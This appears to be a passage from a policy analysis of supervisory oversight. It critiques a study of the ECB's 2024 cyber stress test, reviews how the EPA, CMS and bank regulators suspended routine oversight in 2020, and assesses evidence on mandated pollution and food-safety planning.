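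In *Disciplining Digital Risk*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) asked whether the test made banks spend more on security. Several of them work at the ECB, which gave them access to confidential data. Their main sample has 96 banks with complete records from 2019 to 2024. They left out 2022 because banks reported that year's figures in early 2023, some before the announcement and some after.

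To find the laggards, they predicted each bank's security spending from 29 characteristics, including its size, profits, past attacks, staffing and outdated systems. They then calculated how far actual spending in 2020 and 2021 was above or below the prediction, and labelled the half of the banks that ranked lowest as laggards. Because the label is relative, half the banks would be laggards even if every bank in Europe spent plenty.

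Abidi and colleagues use difference-in-differences to estimate that laggards' security spending rose by 81 percent relative to the other banks' after the announcement. Spending across all the banks rose by about 45 percent, but that figure has no comparison group, so it could reflect anything else that changed after 2021.

The 81 percent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 9 percent to about 200 percent. It also seems sensitive to the researchers' choices. In an earlier draft, *Disciplining Digital Risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) put the increase at 34 percent, using the same number of yearly observations.

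### Would the laggards have caught up anyway?

Suppose a bank normally spends €10 million a year on security but delays a big purchase, so that it spends €7 million in 2021 and €13 million in 2023. A researcher who selects low spenders in 2021 will label it a laggard and then see a large improvement, even though the bank's attitude to security hasn't changed. Any group chosen for unusually low or high figures will tend to move back towards the average.

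The averages for the two groups look a lot like this.

| | Laggards, 2019–21 | Laggards, 2023–24 | Other banks, 2019–21 | Other banks, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending (other banks in 2019–21 = 100) | 53 | 105 | 100 | 115 |
| Share of IT running costs | 5.5% | 9.2% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| Share of all operating costs | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

Security ended up at 9.2 percent of IT running costs in both groups. A stress test could explain why the laggards' share rose, but it is hard to see how it would lower the other banks' share. A few banks with extreme early figures may have inflated the other banks' early average, but drift is what happens when such extreme figures later disappear.

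The effect is also concentrated at the extremes. The relative increase is more than fivefold when Abidi and colleagues compare the lowest quarter of banks with the highest, but it disappears when they compare the two middle quarters. They conclude that the test worked on the most serious laggards. Drift back toward the average would produce the same pattern, because the most extreme figures have the furthest to return.

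The way the study identifies laggards makes this worry more serious. As printed, the prediction model includes a separate constant for each bank, which absorbs the bank's usual level of spending and leaves mainly its departures from that level. A bank would therefore stand out after a couple of years of unusually low spending, but not if it had always spent too little. However, the laggards spent only about half as much as the other banks before the test, which suggests that the label also reflects some lasting differences.

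Abidi and colleagues say they fitted the model to data from 2019 to 2021, but their table lists 464 observations, and 109 banks can supply at most 327 in three years. This may be an error in the table. If they included later years, the problem would be much worse. In a model of this type, each bank's departures from its norm must sum to zero over the whole period, so low figures in 2020 and 2021 would guarantee higher ones in the remaining years taken together.

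In a policy brief, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues reply to the charge that "you defined treatment to find the result". They fixed the laggard label using data from before the announcement, so the later response couldn't have influenced it. If the label uses only earlier data, this answers the charge of hindsight well. But it doesn't address drift, which happens even when researchers choose the group honestly in advance.

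Their better answer is that the two groups' spending followed similar trends before 2023. If 2020 and 2021 had just been lean years for the laggards, their spending should have been relatively higher in 2019, but the researchers found no significant difference in trends. The 2025 draft also mentions placebo tests, which showed no effect in periods without a stress test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only three early years, and two of them were used to classify the laggards.

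A cleaner test would identify laggards using one set of years and measure their starting point in a different year. Researchers could do this fairly easily with a longer series of questionnaires.

### Another law, and more scrutiny for some banks

Even if the laggards' catch-up was real, DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, could have caused much of it instead of the stress test. Abidi and colleagues write that they know of no likely mechanism that would have affected laggards differently at the same time. But DORA entered into force in January 2023, two months before the test was announced, and gave firms two years to comply. Banks that had neglected security presumably had more work to do to comply.

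In *Can Supervisory Scrutiny Discipline Cyber Risk?*, Abidi and colleagues argue that industry trends and growing threats can't easily explain why the response was strongest at the banks that supervisors scrutinised most. They count a bank as highly scrutinised if the test produced unusually severe findings, or if supervisors raised unusually many doubts about the quality of its data.

| Banks compared | Laggards' increase relative to other banks in the same category | Statistically significant? |
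|---|---|---|
| High scrutiny | 90% | Yes |
| Low scrutiny | 21% | No |
| More severe findings | 96% | Yes |
| Less severe findings | 80% | No |

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that there was no effect. The difference between 90 percent under high scrutiny and 21 percent under low scrutiny could easily be chance, given how uncertain both figures are. The comparison by severity of findings is even weaker, because laggards with less severe findings raised their spending almost as much as those with more severe ones. The estimate for the less severe group misses significance mainly because it is noisier.

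The timing is also a problem, because the laggards' spending began to rise in 2023, before supervisors issued their findings in 2024. Banks may have spent more because they expected tough questions, which would fit the theory that they respond to scrutiny before it arrives. Or the banks with the worst defences may have already been repairing them, and then received the most findings because they still had the most left to fix.

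We can't tell from the study whether verification did more than the self-assessment. The ECB chose the 28 banks for closer checks partly for their importance and included all the banks that regulators consider globally systemic. Those 28 differ from the rest in too many ways for a fair comparison, and Abidi and colleagues sensibly don't attempt one. The lack of a comparison is unfortunate because the trade depends heavily on what verification adds to a document. If the ECB had picked even ten of the 28 at random from the medium-sized banks, researchers could have begun to answer the question.

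In their policy brief, Abidi and colleagues recommend targeted scrutiny where supervisors lack capacity, since uniform demands also burden banks already doing enough. The advice is reasonable, but the 2024 test was itself fairly uniform. Every bank had to answer the 395 items, and the ECB didn't pick the 28 banks for having spent too little.

### More spending, but not clearly better security

Security spending is an input and may achieve little, like the idle equipment in the Gujarat factories. Banks also report the spending figures themselves, and after the announcement they had a reason to count more of their costs as security. Abidi and colleagues find that laggards' payments to outside technology suppliers fell relative to other banks', which they interpret as a move towards greater control. But some laggards may have brought work in-house and relabelled it as security.

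The results for attacks and recovery are harder to interpret. Average losses from cyberattacks fell by about 55 percent across all the banks between the two periods. They fell by 67 percent at the other banks but only 34 percent at the laggards, which had increased their spending much more. Average recovery times rose by about 48 percent, although recovery was what the ECB had tested. Detection times fell at the other banks and rose slightly at the laggards. These differences between the groups could all be due to chance, and a single very expensive attack can change the average loss a lot.

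More damaging attacks could have lengthened recovery times even if banks got no worse at recovering. The test may also have taught banks to measure recovery more honestly, much as Italian banks admitted to more bad loans after an inspection. Most encouragingly, laggards formally reported about half as many significant attacks as before, relative to the other banks. Abidi and colleagues accept that changes in what banks chose to report may explain some of this drop.

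The laggards may not have been badly protected to begin with. The paper describes their resilience as materially weaker, with longer detection times. In its own comparison, their detection times were about 15 percent longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their recovery times were about a third shorter. They had also suffered slightly fewer successful attacks. Some of them may have been good at getting security cheaply. Abidi and colleagues answer that efficient banks would have had little need to spend more after the announcement, but a bank that expects close questioning might buy some visible security whether it needs it or not.

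The test probably did push some low spenders to spend more, though nobody can yet say precisely how much. That would still be useful to a supervisor, particularly since the test involved no fines. The result is much weaker evidence that the banks became harder to attack.

### What the postponed questionnaire is worth

Almost everything in this study depends on the IT Risk Questionnaire, the same yearly form that the ECB postponed in July 2026. Abidi and colleagues could not have evaluated the stress test without it, because they used it to identify the laggards beforehand and to measure their spending afterwards. It also supplied the figures on attacks, losses, staff vacancies, outdated systems and recovery times.

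The form also helps supervisors choose which banks to visit. A bank's laggard status had no significant relationship with its overall supervisory score, so a supervisor that relied on the score would have missed many of the low spenders. The ECB also does its own assessment of the controls that banks rate in the form. A bank that rates its defences much higher than the ECB does is a good candidate for an inspection, even if its plan is well written.

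How much a five-month delay matters for this purpose depends on how quickly banks change. If 90 percent of one year's laggards are still laggards the next year, only about 4 percent of the names on the ECB's list would go out of date over an extra five months. If only half are still laggards, about 25 percent would. Both annual rates are invented, but the ECB could calculate the real ones from questionnaires it already holds.

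The answer would also help settle the argument about drift. If low spending usually persists for years, old questionnaires remain a good guide, and the laggards' catch-up after 2023 is more likely to be a real response to the test. If it usually corrects itself within a year or two, the 81 percent figure is doubtful and the ECB needs fresh data more urgently. Anyone who cites the study as proof that scrutiny works should therefore not worry much about a five-month delay, at least for finding laggards.

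The delay does more damage to any evaluation of the 2026 letter. A September round would have recorded the banks' position after the letter but before their plans were due at the end of October. By February, each bank will have told the ECB what it intends to do and will have a reason to give answers that match its plan. Abidi and colleagues discarded a year of data because an announcement fell in the middle of one round. Researchers studying the letter will have a similar problem, and they will have no round between the letter and the plans.

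The year the February answers cover also matters. If it is 2025, the answers will be more than a year old when they arrive. If it is 2026, they will combine months from before and after the letter, and the ECB will have to ask for 2025 separately to avoid a gap.

A shorter form could have avoided most of this. The ECB could have asked in September for perhaps ten figures, such as security spending, unfilled security jobs, unsupported systems and the time taken to install critical fixes, and left the rest until February. The study gives this idea modest support. Only one of the 29 characteristics in its prediction model had a clear relationship with spending, and that one, the ratio of a bank's capital to its total exposures, comes from the banks' financial reports. This suggests that a supervisor could track the laggards for a few months with a small part of the form. It doesn't justify deleting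 the other questions, because a question that doesn't help to predict spending may still reveal a dangerous weakness.

Cancelling the round, as the banks' lobby wanted, would have been much worse than postponing it. Labelling a bank a laggard takes at least two consecutive years of data, to smooth out unusual years, and checking for earlier trends takes several more. Abidi and colleagues used a six-year series and had already lost one of those years.

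## What happened when routine oversight was suspended in 2020

In March 2020, within a few days of one another, regulators in several fields suspended much of their routine work. American environmental officials stopped penalising plants for some missed reports, nursing-home inspectors stopped regular visits, and bank supervisors postponed examinations. These suspensions are harder to study than the lost hours at American banks, because they affected whole industries at once while the pandemic was changing much else. But regulators suspended their work on different terms, which affected some of what followed.

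### Missed pollution reports

American factories, power plants and sewage works measure much of their own pollution and report it to state agencies or to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On 26 March Susan Bodine, the EPA's head of enforcement, announced that the agency didn't expect to penalise plants for routine monitoring, testing or reporting that they missed because of the pandemic. Her memo, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (2020), backdated this policy to 13 March.

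In return, firms had to record what they had missed, when, and how the pandemic had caused it, and show the EPA these records on request. They didn't have to write a plan. Pollution limits still applied, and firms still had to report accidental spills. After the policy ended, firms would have to file any yearly reports they had missed, but the EPA generally wouldn't ask them to make up missed work that was due more often than every three months, so the gaps in monthly data would be permanent.

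The memo gave no end date. Earthjustice's *What EPA's 'Enforcement Discretion' During COVID-19 Really Means*, a critique from an environmental law group, calls this striking because the EPA routinely sets end dates even when nobody knows how long an emergency will last. By mid-June nine states had asked a federal court to block the policy, and the EPA's own watchdog had warned that reduced enforcement put the agency's mission at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Relaxed EPA Enforcement Threatens Mission, Agency Watchdog Says* (2020). The policy ended on 31 August, as Bodine had announced on 29 June.

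Few firms formally used the EPA's 2020 policy. Nost, Breseman and colleagues found in *More Permission to Pollute* that only 325 facilities told the EPA that the pandemic had kept them from filing water pollution reports, but about 16,550 filed late or not at all in March and April. The policy didn't necessarily cause those gaps, since one of the previous three springs had even more missing reports. The drop in smokestack tests is better evidence of a change. Plants carried out about 2,000 fewer tests in March and April than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40 percent.

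Recorded violations of water pollution limits fell by a fifth over the same period. With so many reports missing, the drop doesn't show that the water was cleaner. *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022), by SkyTruth, a group that tracks pollution by satellite, also suggests that information was lost.

State and local agencies, which do nearly all American air inspections, kept their total number of checks nearly level by doing more of them off-site. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) counts 2.1 percent fewer checks of all kinds in the 2020 fiscal year than the average for earlier years. At large plants, on-site checks fell by 25 percent, while full off-site evaluations nearly tripled from a very low level. The fiscal year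 began in October 2019, so if its first half was normal, on-site checks at these plants must have fallen by about half from April 2020.

Changes in the number of checks at large plants also varied widely between states, from an 88 percent fall in one place to a 234 percent rise in another. The inspector general counted the checks but didn't assess their quality, and the EPA hadn't yet worked out whether the desk evaluations were adequate substitutes.

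### Did plants pollute more?

In *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, Persico and Johnson (2020) tested whether the policy made the air dirtier. They split counties by whether they had at least six plants in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of plants that release toxic chemicals. Using daily readings from 24 February to 25 April, they compared how fine-particle pollution changed in the two groups after 26 March, a method called difference-in-differences.

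Pollution rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre more in counties with many plants than in other counties. The working paper gives this increase as both 12 percent and 9 percent. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), gives 11.8 percent and links the extra pollution to 53 percent more Covid-19 cases. An earlier update reported 39 percent more cases and 19 percent more deaths, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. Grist later reported 53 percent for cases and 10 percent for deaths. Estimates that change this much between versions probably depend heavily on the researchers' choices.

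The hardest problem is that the policy began just as states were telling people to stay at home. Suppose spring weather raised pollution by 1 microgram everywhere, while less driving lowered it by 0.9 in a county full of commuters and by only 0.1 in a county full of factories that stayed open. Difference-in-differences would then show a relative increase of 0.8 in the factory county, even though no factory had emitted more.

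Persico and Johnson try to remove such effects by adjusting for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, which they measure with mobile phone data. This helps, but the phone data begin on 22 March, only four days before the memo. The adjustment also assumes that a given drop in travel reduces air pollution by the same amount in every county.

Their pollution equation, as printed in the working paper, accounts for each county's usual pollution level and for the day of the week, but it has no term for a change that affected all counties after 26 March. Pollution rose in both groups, so the estimated increase for counties with many plants may include part of a general rise.

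A smaller study of California, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, compares matched counties before and after the state's shutdown. It suggests that oil companies may have kept polluting as much as before, but it doesn't find enough evidence to conclude the same about manufacturers.

A quick rise in pollution is possible, since a plant can switch off a filter overnight, but none of this work cleanly separates the effects of the policy from those of the lockdowns. The evidence that the EPA lost information is much stronger than the evidence that plants polluted more as a result.

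### Dirtier air on unmonitored days

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) avoids most of this trouble by studying ordinary years. Many American air monitors run only once every six days, on dates the EPA publishes in advance. Zou used satellite images, which also cover the other days, to compare pollution when the monitors were on and when they were off. Because a six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time, weekly patterns such as factories closing on Sundays can't explain a difference.

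The air was about 1.6 percent dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored days. The gap was wider in periods of high pollution, when an area was more likely to break the federal standard. Local authorities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests they were helping to keep readings down. They had an incentive to do so because an area that fails the standard faces stricter rules.

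This is good evidence that people behave differently when they know nobody is measuring, and that the local bodies a supervisor relies on may do so too. The average effect is small, though. Zou's satellite measure isn't directly comparable with readings on the ground, but the gap between Zou's 1.6 percent and Persico and Johnson's nearly 12 percent is another reason to doubt that missed paperwork fully explains the larger figure. The EPA could also reduce the problem cheaply by keeping the monitoring dates secret. Lazear's argument about traffic police suggests that this would work when checks are fairly frequent.

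### Shorter visits to nursing homes

The American nursing-home case is closer to this trade-off, because the regulator dropped broad inspections to concentrate on one urgent danger. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, oversees more than 15,000 homes and pays state inspectors to visit each about once a year. In these visits, called standard surveys, two to five inspectors spend three to five days checking everything from hygiene to residents' rights.

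On 23 March 2020 CMS told the states to suspend standard surveys of nursing homes and do only short infection-control surveys and investigations of complaints of immediate danger. *Onsite Surveys of Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers the first ten weeks. Inspectors made 7,193 visits to 4,805 homes, which was 31 percent of all homes, compared with 53 percent in the same weeks of 2019. In sixteen states they visited fewer than a tenth of the homes. CMS did not set a deadline for visiting every home until June, when it chose 31 July. It later reported that more than 99 percent had received some kind of visit by late August.

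Inspectors cited a fault in 3 percent of the visits, compared with 40 percent a year earlier. Part of that drop reflects the visits' narrower focus on infection control, but citations for poor infection control also fell, from 10 percent of visits to 1 percent. Most of the states the auditors interviewed had sent inspectors first to homes with bad records or many infections, so we would expect inspectors to have found more faults than usual.

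Homes may really have become more careful. CMS had given them the inspectors' checklist and encouraged them to assess themselves, and the pandemic gave staff a clear reason to wash their hands. But the new visits usually involved one or two inspectors for less than two days, which is less than four inspector-days, compared with six to 25 for a standard survey. One state official described visits of about two hours. Inspectors had cited 82 percent of homes for poor infection control between 2013 and 2017, so it's hard to believe that nearly all of them had fixed the problem by April 2020.

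The short visits still did some good. Inspectors found one home that wasn't enforcing handwashing or the use of protective equipment, even though 54 residents had confirmed infections. State officials also said they used the visits to train staff, which citation counts don't measure.

CMS lost another source of information at about the same time. On 13 March it told homes to keep visitors out, and complaints then fell by about half, from 14,592 to 6,911 over the ten weeks. Relatives, who make the most complaints, sent in about a third as many as the year before. Inspectors who look only at infection control depend on other people to notice neglected residents, and the people most likely to notice weren't allowed in that spring.

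The federal government did begin to collect new data. Dicken (2021) told the Senate in *COVID-19 in Nursing Homes* that homes had reported infections and deaths every week since May 2020. The reporting came too late for the first wave, because homes didn't have to report earlier cases.

*COVID-19 in Nursing Homes* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, finds that seven of eight indicators of residents' mental and physical health worsened in 2020. The share of long-term residents with unexplained weight loss, for instance, rose from 15.0 to 19.3 percent. Isolation, illness and staff shortages could easily account for the decline, so the figures don't show that suspending inspections harmed anyone. CMS had also relaxed the deadlines for assessing residents, but homes still filed most assessments on time. Keeping this routine data was valuable because nobody could have measured the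 decline without it.

### The backlog after the pause

CMS allowed standard surveys to resume on 17 August 2020, less than five months after suspending them. It told states to restart "as soon as they have the resources" and gave no date for catching up.

The law requires a standard survey of each nursing home at least every 15 months. In June 2020, 8 percent of homes had gone at least 16 months without one. By the end of May 2021 the figure was 71 percent, or 10,913 homes, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially* (2021). It was still about 40 percent in April 2022, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's *GAO Report Shows Residents' Conditions Worsened on Seven of Eight Key Indicators*.

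Only 29 percent of homes had a standard survey in the 16 months from February 2020. At the normal pace, inspectors would have reached about half of those homes in the seven weeks before the pause. That leaves roughly 15 percent of homes surveyed in the following 14 months, even though CMS had lifted the suspension for most of that period. States could inspect again, but they were still short of inspectors and also had to handle infection-control visits and complaints.

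Five states had visited more than 80 percent of their homes by the end of May 2020, and four of them later had some of the worst backlogs.

| State | Homes without a standard survey for at least 16 months, May 2021 |
|---|---|
| Connecticut | 96% |
| Oregon | 92% |
| California | 88% |
| Washington | 88% |
| Wyoming | 64% |
| All states | 71% |

Inspectors in these states may have kept doing targeted visits at the expense of standard ones, or the states that took the virus most seriously may also have been the slowest to send large teams back into homes. Five states are too few to tell. But a supervisor could clearly respond energetically to the new threat and still end up far behind on the rest of its work.

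A short pause in inspections can leave a backlog that lasts for years. Suppose an agency has 1,200 homes to visit once a year and enough staff for 100 visits a month. A five-month pause leaves it 500 visits behind. At 100 visits a month it will stay 500 behind, and at 110 it will need more than four years to catch up. To clear the backlog faster, it has to hire people, shorten its visits or skip a round at the homes it considers lowest risk.

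### Bank supervisors' relief

On 20 March 2020 the ECB gave banks six more months to fix problems it had found in inspections, and it postponed many of its own decisions and follow-up letters for the same period. It also postponed some inspections and later carried out others remotely. In July it announced that the relief would end in September as planned, except that banks with many bad loans had until March 2021 to submit their plans for reducing those loans.

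The Federal Reserve cut oversight more sharply but ended the cut sooner. On 24 March it stopped most regular examinations of banks with less than $100 billion in assets and postponed much of its work at larger ones. It also gave banks 90 more days to deal with non-critical findings. In June it announced that examinations would resume, mostly off-site.

Both supervisors kept collecting most of their routine data. European banks could file some returns up to a month late, and the Federal Reserve gave small banks a 30-day grace period for certain reports. It still required the largest American banks to submit their capital plans in April, and in June it told them to revise those plans because of the pandemic. The revised plans were a targeted addition to the routine ones, and the Federal Reserve tested them against new scenarios later in the year.

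No study seems to isolate what this relief did. Few banks failed in 2020, but governments were guaranteeing loans and letting borrowers postpone payments, so weak banks could look healthy no matter how little examiners checked them. Researchers might compare banks just above and below the Federal Reserve's $100 billion cut-off, but there aren't many banks of that size, and examiners had cut back on both groups.

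### Why the regulators stopped

Defenders of these suspensions say much of the routine work was impossible or unsafe. Indiana's governor had ordered environmental inspectors to stay away except in emergencies. Protective equipment was hard to get in every state where the auditors interviewed nursing-home inspectors. Officials worried about taking masks from nurses or carrying the virus into homes, and some inspectors were old or ill enough to be in danger. CMS could do little to fill the gap because it had 70 inspectors of its own nationwide, while the states had about 8,400.

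The EPA made a similar case for the firms. Andrew Wheeler, its head at the time, said in the EPA's announcement (2020) that measures to protect workers and the public might keep plants from meeting every federal requirement. Laboratories might also be unable to process samples on time. In McClatchy's *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August* (2020), an EPA official rejected the charge that the agency had suspended the law, saying that she had no power to do so and that "every administration has exercised enforcement discretion".

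This is a good defence of stopping visits in March and April, when a three-day inspection by five people might have killed residents. It's a weaker defence of the terms of the suspensions, because the EPA could have set an end date and extended it if necessary, and CMS could have told states in August 2020 which homes to inspect first. The defence also applies poorly to cyberattacks, since visiting a bank doesn't put anyone's life at risk. A supervisor that delays an inspection because of hackers is choosing to save specialists' time, and it has to show that the time is better used elsewhere.

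### Comparing the terms

| | EPA | CMS | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated end date | None for three months, then 31 August 2020 | None | Six months from March 2020 | None at first; examinations resumed from June |
| Replacement that involved looking | None in the policy, though states did more desk checks | Short infection-control visits | Continued monitoring and remote inspections | Off-site monitoring and revised capital plans |
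| Minimum of data kept | Patchy, with permanent gaps in frequent reports | Most resident assessments, and weekly infection counts from May | Most regular returns, some of them late | Most regular returns, some of them late |
| Plan for the backlog | Late yearly reports, but no catch-up on frequent ones | No deadline or order of priority | New deadlines six months later | 90 more days for most findings |

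The bank supervisors did best on these four points, but they also had the easiest job. They can learn a lot about a bank from its accounts, whereas inspectors have to visit a nursing home to notice some signs of neglect. The supervisors' better record may therefore be due as much to the nature of banking as to how well they designed the relief.

An end date for a suspension seems to matter mainly because it forces somebody to decide whether to continue it. In July 2020 the ECB had to say publicly whether banks still needed relief, and it mostly said no. But an end date isn't enough if the regulator can't do the postponed work when the suspension ends. CMS lifted its suspension before the EPA's policy expired, but CMS inspectors were still catching up in 2022.

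The nursing homes also show that a replacement for routine inspections can find very little even when inspectors still visit. A supervisor can guard against this by giving a few randomly chosen firms the full inspection as well as the short one. If CMS had done this at even 100 homes once inspectors had enough masks, it would have learned whether the 3 percent figure reflected safer homes or shorter visits. The inspector general recommended that CMS assess what the new surveys were achieving.

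Supervisors can catch up on postponed reports much more easily than on postponed inspections. A hundred firms can file late reports in the same week, as banks will if they meet the ECB's new date for its 2026 questionnaire, but the same few inspectors would have to carry out a hundred late inspections. A supervisor that wants to free time quickly should therefore prefer to delay reports, and delay an inspection only after setting a new date and finding the staff for it.

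## What studies of mandated planning found

A supervisor that gives up reports or inspections in return for plans needs to know how much the plans achieve. The best evidence comes from American factories. From around 1990, fourteen states began requiring manufacturers to plan how to use and release fewer toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed its law after residents of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, recount that campaigners looked likely to win a ban on many chemicals, so industry negotiated a planning duty instead. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out.

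### Fourteen states that required plans

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. Plants with a planning duty reduced their toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to engage in source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that Bennear presented the size of the effect at a Harvard conference, where she said plants with a planning duty cut toxic releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

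Sixty thousand pounds seems like a lot for one plant. The plants that Bui and Kapon studied in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011) released about 197,000 pounds a year on average, so 60,000 pounds would be roughly 30 percent of that. But the two samples differ, and a few very large polluters dominate any average in pounds. Big cuts at a few of them could produce much of the result even if most plants wrote a plan and did little else.

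Every plant in Bennear's comparison had to report its releases to the federal Toxic Release Inventory, whether or not its state required a plan. The study therefore shows what planning adds when results are already measured and public. Neighbours and officials could see whether a plant's releases fell after it made a plan. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for a bank's exposure to hackers, so a bank's plan may put less pressure on its managers.

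Massachusetts firms may also have had an unusual reason to take planning seriously. They had just avoided a ban, and campaigners could have asked for one again if releases had stayed high. A bank or an AI developer has less reason to take planning seriously if it doesn't expect a weak plan to lead to a tougher rule.

### Releases that factories report themselves

Plants supply the figures in the register, and a plant reports a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a chemical and releases 3,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its releases will probably fall by about 90 pounds, but its reported releases will fall from 3,000 pounds to zero.

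This problem may be large. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's paper, summarises a companion study of Massachusetts, where up to 40 percent of the reported decline in releases may be due to plants falling below the threshold. The state claims that its planning law was at least partly responsible for an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions. If 40 percent of that fall was not real, the actual reduction would be about 52 percent. Coglianese and Lazer also note that many New England states without comparable laws had better-than-average declines.

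Thresholds bias Bennear's comparison only if plants in the planning states fell below them more often than plants elsewhere. Those plants had an added reason to do so, because using slightly less of a chemical may free a plant from planning as well as reporting. The extra source reduction projects are somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that plants changed how they worked. But plants report those projects themselves too, and counting projects doesn't measure their results. According to *The impact of pollution prevention*, most earlier research on such projects consisted of case studies of particular companies or chemical processes.

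The companion study also suggests that supervisors looking for laggards may put a plant in the wrong group 45 percent of the time if they sort plants into four groups by reported releases and ignore the threshold. Purely voluntary figures are probably worse. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used mandatory reports because earlier work had found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas cuts that companies chose to disclose.

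### Advice, fees and penalties

By 1991, 48 states had pollution prevention programmes, most of which offered help or tightened reporting. Bui and Kapon used the different starting dates to estimate the programmes' effects at 6,486 plants between 1988 and 2003. They distinguish six measures: technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for not reporting. None of these is a duty to plan, so their study doesn't retest Bennear's finding, but it shows what else could have produced it. If states that required plans were also more likely to send experts into factories, Bennear's estimate of the effect of planning would include some of the experts' effect.

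Bui and Kapon found that a state programme reduced a plant's releases by 11 to 15 percent on average. They also repeated the analysis with false start dates, a year or more before each programme began, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that releases were already falling faster in those states.

The measures had different effects. Technical assistance, such as telephone hotlines and visits by experts, reduced releases by about 20 percent, but only for chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act didn't already regulate. Penalties for not reporting reduced reported releases by about 23 percent, almost entirely for chemicals that the Act did regulate. Filing fees raised reported releases by about 22 percent. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011), an earlier version of the study, suggests that the increase occurred because plants reported more carefully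 once they had to send regulators a summary with their payment, since overstating releases was safer than understating them.

Bui thinks the penalties worked where regulators could check a plant's figures and failed where they couldn't. This is plausible and fits the Gujarat trials, but the statistics behind it are weaker than they look. For chemicals outside the Clean Air Act, the estimated effect of penalties is still a 13 percent reduction, though the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

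The same caution applies to a comparison between states. Programmes that began before 1990 reduced releases by about 28 percent, while those that began after 1990 had no statistically significant effect. But the estimate for the later programmes is compatible with anything from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 28 percent, so they may have worked just as well.

Bui and Kapon's alternative explanation is that plants in the later states had already learned from plants in the earlier ones. For each plant, they measured the share of plants in the same industry in other states that had access to advice or outreach. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the plant's releases fell by about 10 percent, nearly as much as its own state's programme achieved. This effect is surprisingly large, and part of it could have come from industries that were cleaning up quickly for other reasons.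 Still, if knowledge spreads this well within an industry, a supervisor that promptly tells all its banks what the best plans contain may do more good than one that only collects the plans.

Some states also set targets for reducing releases by a certain date, with no penalty for missing them. In those states, total reported releases rose after the programme began and rose further after the target date. Bui and Kapon find this hard to explain and suspect that the small number of states and overlapping federal rules distorted the result. The rise disappears for chemicals outside the Clean Air Act, but there is still no clear reduction across these states.

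### Whether the gains last

Some of the benefits Bui measured faded. In states that started early, releases fell a lot after educational outreach, but the reduction shrank over the following years. Bui attributes this to plants responding partly to avoid stricter rules, then relaxing when the rules didn't come. She asks whether the changes in behaviour were permanent. The later version with Kapon is more encouraging about technical assistance, whose effect did not change significantly over time.

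Bui's draft also attributes a 65 to 76 percent fall in releases to the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. That is hard to believe, because the Act applied to the whole country at once and the data offer no way to separate its effect from other national changes after 1990. The paper with Kapon instead makes the much more modest estimate that each $100,000 in federal grants to a state reduced releases there by 1 to 1.5 percent.

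### Meat and fish plants

Most of the evidence on food safety compares outcomes before and after plants adopted Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), the planning system described earlier. American meat and fish plants began to follow it in 1997 and 1998. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* in meat and poultry then became 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, illnesses from the seven foodborne bacteria that federal health officials tracked fell by 23 percent. Coglianese and Lazer warn that neither figure controls for anything else that might have changed.

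One confounder is that the Department of Agriculture also set limits on *Salmonella*. A plant that had to pass a *Salmonella* test had a good reason to reduce it with or without a written hazard analysis, so the fall may be due as much to the limit as to the plan.

The poor quality of the plans makes this more likely. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the planning rule at 44 of them. Forty-two plants hadn't fully analysed their hazards. Other plants may have done better if the department picked these because it was already worried about them. Even so, either incomplete plans still do some good, or something else made the meat cleaner.

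An incomplete hazard analysis is a clear example of Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends. Meat inspectors were on site continuously and could see whether workers followed the plan, but most weren't qualified to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan. Inspectors also recorded repeated violations inconsistently, partly because each plant had its own plan and the department hadn't defined what counted as a repeat. The ECB could have the same problem when its supervisory teams compare a hundred plans, each with its own measures and limits.

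Fish plants got much less attention. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited each processor once a year and examined one product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still violated it. The FDA found that sanitary practices had improved, but it didn't track contamination in seafood as the Department of Agriculture did in meat.

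### Chemical accidents

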